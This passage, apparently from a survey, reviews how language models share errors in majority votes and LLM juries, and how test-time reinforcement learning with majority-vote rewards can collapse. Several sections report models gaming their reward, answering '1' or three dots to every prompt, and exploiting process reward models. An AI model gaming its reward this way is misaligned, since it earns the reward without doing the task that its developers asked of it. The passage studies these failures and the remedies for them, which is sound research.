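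The correlation φ counts two models as failing together even when they give different wrong answers. Different wrong answers harm a majority vote less than matching ones, so two groups of models with the same effective number of votes can have very different majority-vote accuracy.

### Similar errors across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard, compared with 13% expected from random choice. On the smaller one, the figures were 60% and 33%. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither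 company has announced any connection between the two models.

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only modestly. On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company matched on 6.6 percentage points more of their joint errors, and two with the same base architecture on 7.6 points more. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a much larger effect there. In the fitted model, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched on about 13 points more of their joint errors than two average ones. Goel and colleagues also found, using their accuracy-adjusted measure, that leading models' mistakes become more similar as capability increases. If that trend continues, a panel of the best available models will be more accurate than a panel of older ones, but voting will correct a smaller share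 of the mistakes its models still make.

Li and Hai found a similar level of dependence in a different kind of task, in which 28 models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to math problems, programs and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Open models from different families had an average error correlation of about 0.6 between the hidden scores of the one-factor model. For voters with an accuracy of 0.8, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between votes, close to Kohli's 0.39.

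Repeated samples from one model were even more alike, with an average correlation of 0.84 on the same scale. A vote among three samples hardly reduced the cost of errors. After adjusting for capability and task, Li and Hai found that belonging to the same family had no clear effect on how often two models wrongly approved the same item.

### How shared errors affect a vote

To measure how much correlated errors lower a panel's accuracy, Kohli simulated judges that were as accurate as the real ones but voted independently. Each simulated judge confused one label with another at the same rates as its real counterpart, measured separately for items with low, moderate and high disagreement among human annotators. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time in the simulation, compared with 72.0% for the real panel.

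All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had voted independently, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item. The judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was correct on 90.9% of them. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was useful evidence, but a developer who skipped human checks on unanimous items would have accepted a wrong label on about one in eleven of them.

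Changing how the votes were combined made little difference. Dawid and Skene's model reached 70.7% accuracy, slightly worse than a plain majority, and weighting votes by each judge's known accuracy reached 72.2%. Having the judges reason step by step first made their errors more correlated, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Removing a judge improved the panel in six of nine cases. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors resembled those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

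A forecasting experiment illustrates that a high correlation between models' errors doesn't always mean that they share misconceptions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models act almost like one.

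The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors shows little about what the models have in common, because Spiro calculates an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Every model's error on a question includes the same outcome, so the errors would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters pick probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, ignoring both the question and each other. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. Better evidence of shared errors is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias, because it is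 in the same direction for all three.

### Panels compared with their best member

A developer might do better by using the strongest model alone, even when voting improves on the typical model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions written for the study and reviewed by legal experts. The average model answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the majority vote answered 84.3% correctly. But Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% correctly, and three other models also beat the vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so for most of the vote's mistakes, a minority of models had the correct answer but were outvoted.

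When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues take this as evidence of shared misconceptions. How far this figure exceeds chance is unclear. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it would average 67% for two failing models guessing at random among three wrong options, and it would always be 100% for a single failing model.

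Panels of small models have also done little better than their best member. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters on judging whether another model's answer was right, then tried every panel of three from the top five. The table compares this result with the others.

| Task | Voters | Best member | Panel vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, three labels (Kohli) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
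| SNLI, three labels (Kohli) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| AlphaNLI, two options (Kohli) | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| RewardBench, better of two responses (Kohli) | 9 | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Colombian law, four options (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Marking answers right or wrong (Laddha and colleagues) | 3 | 89.55% | 89.61% |

The two small gains in the table are within the margin of error. The small judges also saw the reference answer, so they mainly had to compare two answers, and their errors may be weak evidence about a panel that has to find the answer itself.

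In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, Ali (2026) uses simple arithmetic to explain why a combined vote has difficulty beating its best member. Suppose one model is right on 80% of questions, another on 70%, and both on 62%. The weaker model alone is right on 8% of questions, where adding it could correct the answer. The stronger model alone is right on 18%, where adding the weaker one could introduce an error. The difference between these two shares always equals the difference in accuracy, which is ten percentage points here. Adding the weaker model therefore improves accuracy only if the combined vote sides with it more than 2.25 times as often when it alone is right as when the stronger model alone is right.

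Ali tested combining two models' votes on every pair from a group of ten open models. Each model answered every question 24 times, and the stronger model's votes received 60% of the weight. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the combined vote was right on about 34% of the questions that only the weaker model had got right, and wrong on about 17% of those that only the stronger model had got right. At those rates, adding the weaker model helps only if the accuracy gap between the two models is no more than about the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right.

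Twenty of the 45 pairs scored higher than their stronger member on SuperGPQA, by at most 2.7 points. Only 11 did so on GPQA Diamond, and seven on a set of digital forensics investigations, where the models differed more in ability. With equal weights, the average pair on SuperGPQA did slightly worse than its stronger member. The best pairs were models of similar ability that tended to miss different questions, not the two most accurate models.

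### Where voting across models helps

A developer without labelled questions may not know which model in a panel is best, so the average member is often a better comparison than the best one. Someone who has only one model, or must choose between several untested ones, would gain from a panel that beats the average member. The Colombian panel did so by about ten points, and Kohli's panel did so by about four and a half on MNLI. Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of smaller models could outperform a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli notes that they compared panels with the average judge, so the best judge may still have beaten the panel.

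*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for using a panel of models rather than repeated samples from one. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared two ways of choosing among them. Self-consistency chose the most common answer, while the panel method chose the solution whose answer had the most support from Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each of which had solved the problem once. On the 674 difficult mathematics problems in OlympiadBench, accuracy was 65.4% with self-consistency and 72.6% with the panel. On AIME 2024, the panel raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%, the highest score possible with those 12 solutions, but the contest has only 30 problems. The panel gained 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.6 on GPQA Diamond, though the GPQA Diamond gain was too small to rule out chance.

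Part of this gain could come from the other three models being better than Qwen. To separate accuracy from diversity, Liu also compared votes among different models with votes among samples of the same model, averaged over the four models, so that the voters' average accuracy was the same in both cases. Votes among different models were still clearly more accurate on AIME 2024, by 12.5 to 16.7 points, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Liu acknowledges that a panel vote does not beat the strongest member when members differ greatly in ability.

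In Liu's panel, the average error correlation was 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models of one family, and 0.47 between models of different families. By Kish's formula, four votes are equivalent to 1.3 independent votes when they come from one model and 1.7 when they come from different families. The correlation between families was higher than among Kohli's nine judges, yet voting helped Liu's panel, which answered hard mathematics problems, more than it helped Kohli's judges. The answer format probably explains much of this difference. Kohli's judges had only two or three labels to choose from, whereas wrong answers to a mathematics problem can differ from one another, so two correct votes out of four can be enough to win.

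Liu measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer and concluded that shared misconceptions are rare in mathematics and more common in science. The results are less clear-cut if we account for how often the panel was wrong at all.

| Benchmark | Panel wrong | All four give the same wrong answer | Unanimous share of the panel's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
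| MATH-500 | 4.4% | 0.4% | 9% |
| OlympiadBench | 26.6% | 4.0% | 15% |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.1% | 3.0% | 5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.2% | 14.3% | 26% |

Unanimous errors were rare on GSM8K and MATH-500 partly because the models made few errors overall. On GSM8K, about half of the panel's errors were unanimous, compared with one in twenty on GPQA. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, and these are the useful figures for a developer deciding whether to trust such answers.

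The GPQA results need particular caution, because the panel scored only 36.9%. Ali found that ten much smaller models scored between 53.5% and 88.1% on the same 198 questions when each model's answer was chosen by a vote over 24 samples. Liu's prompts or grading may therefore have caused many good answers to be counted as errors.

Panels can also vote on computer programs. Because programs rarely match word for word, Liu treated two as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on a set of test inputs, much as in N-version programming. When all the models' programs agreed, 95.2% passed further tests, compared with 52.9% when they split. Agreement is therefore a useful signal despite shared faults, although having about one in twenty agreed programs fail would be unacceptable for aircraft software.

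Some panels outperform their best member by deliberating instead of only voting. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of open models judged whether pieces of reasoning were sound. After deliberating, the panels scored 10.8 to 15.4 points higher than their best member on a measure that balances the two kinds of error. The test had only about 200 items, but the gain was well outside the margin of error. Unlike voting, deliberation gives a model with a good argument a chance to persuade the others, but it can also spread a bad argument. Laddha and colleagues found that debate made their small judges less accurate in every arrangement they tried.

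### Why different models make the same mistakes

Models learn from overlapping collections of web pages and books, so shared training data is a natural explanation for shared errors. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies trained models on deliberately different data and compared their mistakes. Spiro lists common data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes but does not separate them. In several studies, coming from the same company or model family had only a small effect on how often models shared errors. This doesn't rule out shared data as a cause, since competing companies may use much of the same text.

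Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that shared errors don't require common training data. Their students had different backgrounds and wrote their programs separately, but still overlooked the same special cases. Some parts of a problem may make a particular mistake likely. Careful testing may also remove occasional slips but leave misunderstandings that many people share. Something similar could explain why more accurate models have more similar errors. As models make fewer careless mistakes, a growing share of their errors may come from questions with an especially tempting wrong answer.

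Question difficulty can make models fail together even if nothing else connects them. Kohli tried to account for this by using disagreement among human annotators to measure difficulty. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar human difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so this kind of difficulty explained only a small part of the correlation. But questions that people find easy can be hard for models. If every judge misread a sentence in the same way, this test would count that as evidence of dependence, even if the judges found it difficult for unrelated reasons.

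Kim and colleagues deal with difficulty differently, by looking only at questions that both models get wrong, so their measure doesn't rise merely because the same questions are hard for both. It can still rise if one wrong option looks more plausible than the others, or if models prefer certain options whatever the question is. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gave GPT-4o the answer options from nine problems without the questions. The model still strongly favoured particular options, sometimes the same wrong ones it had chosen with the question included. Agreement on a wrong option can therefore come from how the option is worded.

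Sometimes the models lack information they need to answer a question. Of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian study, two depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, and one on a court ruling issued after their training data ended. Manrique and colleagues classed others as ambiguous or as matters on which legal scholars disagree. A new panel would probably fail on these questions too, but models given the missing documents could answer some of them correctly.

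The answer key or the grading may also be wrong. Bradley examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro and found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same option and the key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Liu inspected the six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of the answers were right but in a form that the grading program did not recognise. The other four were real errors. In one, every model gave an amount of energy per mole when the key required it per gram.

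Faulty answer keys cannot explain most shared errors. In Bradley's data, a typical pair of models were both wrong on more than 4,000 of the same questions and gave the same wrong answer far more often than chance predicts. Seven flawed questions would hardly change that. Li and Hai avoided much of the problem by inserting faults themselves, so they knew those items were faulty. They put one arithmetic error into half of their mathematics solutions and altered 157 programs so that each failed an official test. The models' errors were still correlated. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed on the label.

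Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions and every model answers those questions correctly. For a model that misses 30% of the other questions, the key's errors account for about 6% of the model's apparent errors. For a model that misses only 2%, they account for about half, and all equally strong models will share them. This could explain some of the reported rise in error similarity with capability, so researchers who study the strongest models need to check the questions on which the models agree with each other but disagree with the key.

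## Training experiments that reward agreement with the majority

Unlike the voting measured so far, training that rewards agreement with the majority changes the model itself. It has raised accuracy almost as much as training on correct answers, but it has also led some models to give the same answer to every question.

### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of questions that have no answer key. The model answers each question several times, and each response gets the majority reward, which is 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then compares the rewards of all responses to the same question. GRPO, the algorithm used in most of these experiments, calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the average of those rewards from the response's own reward and dividing by their standard deviation. It then makes responses with a positive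 advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If a share f of the responses match the majority answer, each matching response has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), and each of the others has −√(f/(1 − f)). In the opening example, each of the nine responses ending in 84 has an advantage of 0.88, and each of the other seven has −1.13. The algorithm usually also penalizes moving too far from the starting model. The updated model then generates the responses that determine the majority answers for the next batch.

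In 2022, Huang and colleagues had already trained a model without reinforcement learning, by having it imitate its own responses that matched the majority answer. These methods usually stop after one round or a few, and Zuo and colleagues regard the starting model's majority accuracy as the natural limit of such training. Taking a new majority vote at every step removes that limit, because the labels can improve as the model does, though they can also worsen if the model does.

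### Gains on unlabelled test questions

Zuo and colleagues tested their method, TTRL, on six models and four benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained a model on the test questions without the answers, then measured how often a single response to those questions was correct. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
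| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% → 23.3% | 34.8% → 56.6% | 60.5% → 80.5% | 31.8% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
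| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The paper's best-known result is a 211% gain on AIME 2024, from 12.9% to 40.2%. Gains on the science questions of GPQA Diamond were much smaller, and one model got slightly worse. Two models that reason at length also improved on AIME 2024, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B from 66.7% to 75.0% and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on from 72.5% to 82.5%. The contest has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain is three problems.

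A developer could instead take a majority vote among samples from the starting model, which requires no training. In Liao and colleagues' tests, a vote among 16 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right 65.0% of the time on MATH-500 and 19.2% on AIME 2024. After TTRL, a single response from the model did better on MATH-500, the easier benchmark, at 73.0%, but worse on AIME 2024, at 15.8%. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Zuo and colleagues found that single responses after training beat the starting model's vote among 64 samples on every benchmark they tried.

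They also trained this 7B model on MATH-500 with a gold reward. Its accuracy rose along nearly the same curve as with the majority reward, even though the gold reward gave the model the true answers to the test questions.

Some of the improvement carries over between questions, since training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on the others. Some of it may come from learning to format answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, attribute the early gains from such rewards to this. Base models may have had the most to gain from learning the format. Some models improve even under deliberately spurious rewards, so a large gain does not prove that the votes supplied good labels.

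### Early parity and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used separate questions for training and testing, and trained for longer. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, also rewards agreement with the majority answer. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 responses to each of 16 problems. They ran the experiment with three sets of training problems and measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

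On 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset and on 919 older AIME problems, the majority reward matched the best accuracy that the gold reward achieved, about double the starting model's accuracy. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, the two rewards produced similar gains at first. Accuracy with the majority reward then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and fell, while accuracy with the gold reward kept rising slowly. The peak was about 75% of what the gold reward eventually achieved. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training lasted more than two passes through the data.

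As accuracy fell, the reward for agreeing with the majority jumped and the model's output probabilities moved sharply away from their starting values. Shafayat and colleagues read the responses and found strings of nearly random tokens followed by the same template answer, almost regardless of the question.

### Why one answer to every question earns full reward

A response earns a reward of 1 if it gives the majority answer and 0 otherwise, so the average reward on a question is the share of samples that give that answer. The average reaches its maximum of 1 when all the samples agree. A model that is always right earns this maximum, but so does a model that always answers "1". Qwen3-1.7B-Base nearly always answered "1" by the time its accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving every question the same answer is an optimal strategy under this reward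 and can be easier to learn than solving the problems.

The model uses the same weights for every question, which helps explain how training reaches this strategy. *Don't Peek at the Answer* analyses a simplified model in which each possible answer has a score that affects its probability on every question. If "1" happens to win the vote on several questions, training raises its score, which makes "1" more probable on all the others as well. It then wins more votes, and its score rises again.

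The penalty for moving away from the starting model does little to stop this. The penalty is a sum over the tokens of a response, so changing a few answer tokens adds much less to it than changing a page of reasoning. In measurements during majority-reward training, the probabilities of answer tokens changed much more than those of reasoning tokens. One response correctly found that a graph had vertical asymptotes at −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then gave 1 as its final answer.

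When every sample agrees, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero and the reward no longer changes the weights. If one response out of 16 disagrees, it gets an advantage of −3.87, while the other 15 get +0.26 each. GRPO then makes the dissenting answer less probable, even if it is the only correct one.

### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues worked out what a majority reward does to a single question. They start from a common training objective, which is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the current ones. If the majority answer is fixed, the ideal update multiplies the probability of every response with that answer by c = e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. An answer with probability p therefore ends up with probability

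pc/(pc + 1 − p).

Suppose the majority answer has a probability of 0.40 and c is 2. Each ideal update doubles the answer's odds, so its probability rises to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.60), or 0.57, after the first update, 0.73 after the second and 0.84 after the third. These numbers are the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. If the majority answer is wrong and the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.30, three updates reduce the correct answer's probability to 0.08.

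These numbers show the direction of training but not its speed. *Don't Peek at the Answer* sets β to 0.005, which makes c equal to e²⁰⁰, so a single ideal update would make the majority answer practically certain. Each real update moves the model only a small step towards the ideal one.

The sharpening theorem concerns repeated steps of this kind. It assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable. He and colleagues conclude that its probability converges to 1, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) at each step. This rate is for ideal updates, so real training can be slower. Convergence to 1 would also require a somewhat stronger second assumption, because a probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1. In the limit, the model gives only the majority answer, and the different lines of reasoning that lead to it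 keep their original proportions.

If the theorem applied to every question, a trained model would be exactly as accurate as a majority vote from the starting model. Training would remove the need for repeated sampling, but it would never correct a wrong majority answer.

He et al. ran a closely related experiment that rewarded a model's own confidence, measured by low entropy, instead of agreement with a majority. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one problem at a time, for 100 rounds each. They then tested the model by always taking its most probable token. Training changed whether the response was correct in only three of the 25 runs, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model mostly became more certain of the answer it already favoured.

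Training with a majority reward can reduce the number of different problems a model solves, even when its average accuracy holds steady or rises. *Don't Peek at the Answer* reports this for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was trained on test questions with a majority reward. Before training, the model solved seven of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 at least once in 16 attempts. Afterward, it solved two problems in all 16 attempts and never solved the other 28. Its average accuracy hardly changed, from 6.9% to 6.7%. On MATH-500, its average accuracy rose from 44.4% to 52.5%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts fell from 65.0% to 57.8%.

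The theorem treats each question separately, so it does not explain why TTRL can beat the starting model's vote, or why a model starts answering "1" to questions on which "1" was never the majority answer. In both cases, training on some questions changes the majority answer on others, which the theorem assumes cannot happen.

### When collapse happens

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five rewards that need no labels. One was the majority reward, and the other four measured the model's confidence in different ways. For each reward, they varied the sampling temperature, the number of responses, the size of each update and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after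 about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers it. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. The majority reward and a measure called self-certainty degraded most slowly, and neither caused a collapse within one pass through the data.

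The results depend heavily on the starting model. With a majority reward, the base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. A Qwen model of the same size that had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout the run. Even a strong starting model can still get worse during training. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.3% to 79.8% on a mathematics test and then fell to 75.1% over ten passes through the training data.

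He et al. suggest using the time to collapse as a test of which models are worth training. They recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority rewards agreed with the gold rewards. Among seven models, those that lasted longer generally gained more from separate training with a gold reward, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They say the test needs no correct answers, but their definition of collapse compares majority rewards with gold ones, so a developer without an answer key would need another sign of collapse.

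Whether the model collapses also depends on the amount of training data. In runs of 600 steps, it did not collapse when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but consistently did when trained on 512 or more. He and colleagues think that a small set lets the model memorise answers without changing how it behaves elsewhere. They also trained it on 32 problems chosen because nearly all the starting majority answers were wrong. The model became more consistent in its wrong answers to those problems, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC rose, possibly because wrong labels can still push a model in a useful direction.

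Wang and colleagues report an apparently opposite result. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 0.8% and almost all the majority answers were wrong. Agreement among the samples rose to nearly 100% while accuracy fell to zero. All four training methods they tried collapsed on this benchmark.

The two results are compatible because accuracy was measured on different questions. Wang and colleagues tested the model on the same problems it had trained on, while He and colleagues tested it on other problems. In both experiments, the model became confidently wrong about its training questions. Training on a small set can therefore leave a model's general ability intact but still fail to produce correct answers to the questions that a developer wanted answered.

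Wang and colleagues ran TTRL with five models on six benchmarks. They measured accuracy at the end of training rather than when it was highest, which makes their results useful to someone who can't tell when to stop training. Accuracy improved in 23 of the 30 combinations, and in the other seven it fell or the run collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all six benchmarks. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro.

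### Results outside mathematics

Most of these experiments train on mathematics, where a program can easily count matching answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems and also tested them on other tasks. The table compares the starting model with copies trained on either majority or gold rewards.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: start | Majority | Gold | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: start | Majority | Gold |
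|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 4.6% | 18.4% | 12.8% | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| CRUX (reasoning about programs) | 27.4% | 52.2% | 53.7% | 24.7% | 30.8% | 32.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 40.6% | 42.7% | 41.5% | 54.4% | 48.4% | 50.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 44.0% | 43.8% | 45.1% | 32.0% | 33.9% | 34.3% |

The majority reward did about as well as the gold reward on both programming tests, and better on LiveCodeBench. This shows that gains from mathematics training can carry over to code, but the models never voted on programs during training, so it doesn't show that majority answers would be good labels for code. Llama became worse at following instructions under both rewards, so the mathematics training was probably responsible, not the use of votes.

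The gains do not always carry over to science. In *RESTRAIN*, training Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 DAPO problems with a majority reward raised its score from 32.2% to 33.6% on GPQA Diamond and from 58.3% to 59.4% on the science and technology questions of MMLU. Training with the gold reward raised the scores to 38.7% and 73.7%.

Open-ended writing has no final answer to count, so in a test on writing tasks, *Don't Peek at the Answer* rewarded low entropy in the finished text instead of agreement. The model soon learned to answer nearly every request with three dots. As with the answer "1" in mathematics, this earned a high reward because the model could produce the same text whatever the request.

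### Remedies and what they can correct

Researchers have tried to prevent these failures by addressing different causes. Most of their methods still depend entirely on the model's own outputs.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Brings in outside evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training early | Collapse after a period of improvement | Yes, if labelled questions determine when to stop |
| Vote only once, before training | Labels that get worse along with the model | No |
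| Abstain on weak majorities | Majority answers with little support | No |
| Encourage varied responses | Correct answers disappearing from the samples | No |
| Mask the answer tokens | Learning a popular answer without the reasoning | No |
| Have the model review the candidates | Correct answers that lose the vote | No |
| Check responses with tools | Wrong answers that win the vote | Yes |

Early stopping leaves the reward unchanged but selects the version of the model from the point in training when it performed best. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small labelled set to find that point. When *Don't Peek at the Answer* used labelled problems this way, training with the majority reward produced between 75% and 83% of the average improvement from the gold reward, depending on the model. A developer without labels could check whether the model gives the same answer to different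 questions. That would catch a model that always answers "1", but it would miss one that confidently gives a different wrong answer to each question.

Shafayat and colleagues also proposed taking the majority vote only once, before training, so that a deteriorating model cannot change its own labels. *RESTRAIN* compared this method with TTRL, which repeats the vote during training, on Qwen3-4B-Base. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 38.0% before training, 42.2% with repeated votes, 43.1% with fixed labels and 51.4% with a gold reward. The benefit of fixing the labels was small, perhaps because many of the original majority answers were wrong.

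Weak majorities are a particular problem under GRPO. If only four of 16 responses match the majority answer, each has an advantage of 1.73, about twice what each matching response gets when nine match. Together, the four push the model almost as hard as the nine would. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, therefore reward the majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise rare answers that come from unusually uncertain responses, reasoning that wrong answers are easier to identify than right ones.

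With 32 responses per question, this method gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B an average accuracy of 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for TTRL. About 70% of that advantage came from one benchmark, Minerva, where TTRL reached 14.5% before deteriorating and the new method reached 41.6%. With Qwen2.5-3B, the averages were closer, at 34.7% and 33.1%.

*RESTRAIN* weights every answer according to its votes, gives less weight to questions the starting model answered inconsistently, and penalises all responses to a question when no answer has enough support. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base to an average of 51.0%, 0.4 points below the gold reward. The small gap depends on the science and technology questions of MMLU, where *RESTRAIN* scored 80.9% and the gold reward 73.7%. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the gold reward was ahead by an average of 2.9 points.

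Wang and colleagues make more cautious updates when the vote is close, and reuse earlier answers on which all the model's samples agreed. Their method matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but two of the 24 are ties in which every method collapsed. They designed it for majorities that would change if the developer drew new samples. No rule that relies on the strength of a majority can detect when a strong majority is wrong. In the opening example, 84 has 56% of the votes and leads by 31 points, so Yan and colleagues' method would reward it even if 42 were correct.

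Encouraging variety makes correct but uncommon answers more likely to remain among the samples, though it doesn't identify which answers are correct. The ETMR method does this by starting alternative continuations at points where the model is uncertain. *RESTRAIN* reports that, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ETMR scored higher than TTRL on AIME 2024 (16.9% compared with 10.0%) but lower on MATH-500 (59.5% compared with 63.7%).

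*Don't Peek at the Answer* proposes masking to block the way its model learned to answer "1". The votes still determine the reward, but the algorithm uses the reward to change only the probabilities of tokens outside the answer, mainly the reasoning. To earn more reward, the model has to change the reasoning that leads to the answer. The full method also gives partial credit to less common answers and asks the model to compare pairs of responses. It achieved 91% to 97% of the gold reward's average improvement on three models and remained stable for ten passes through the data. Without the mask, training collapsed again. Training also stayed stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual reward signal, but it deteriorated gradually at half and collapsed quickly at three-quarters.

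Masking stops the model from learning an answer separately from its reasoning, but it cannot correct a wrong majority answer. If most samples misread a question in the same way, the algorithm will reinforce the misreading.

Reviewing the candidate answers can recover a correct one that loses the vote. In *Beyond Majority Voting: Self-Reflective Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) have the model summarise one response for each different answer and choose the most plausible answer as the label, even if it isn't the most common. On AIME 2024, this raised Qwen3-8B from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points more than TTRL. However, the same model produces and judges the candidates, so it may accept a mistake for the same reason it made it.

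Tools can supply evidence that does not come from the model's preferences. Liao and colleagues checked each response by running its calculations as a program, which improved a single vote only slightly. When they also used this check to set the training reward, each of five models had an average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than with TTRL. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. On MATH-500, the improvement was 0.2 points on the easiest problems and 2.0 on the hardest.

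The program follows the response's own reasoning, so it can expose a faulty calculation more easily than a misunderstanding of the question. If a response solves the wrong equation correctly, the program may confirm its answer. Tests written separately for a piece of code, or a formal proof checker, would provide more independent evidence, but few tasks have them.

An outside judge can also make training less stable if the model learns to exploit it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* tested three reward models that score the steps of a response's reasoning. Training collapsed within about 40 training steps with each one. Accuracy fell from about 53% to 2.2% with one reward model and to zero with the other two.

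## Gradient measurements of why wrong majority labels can still help

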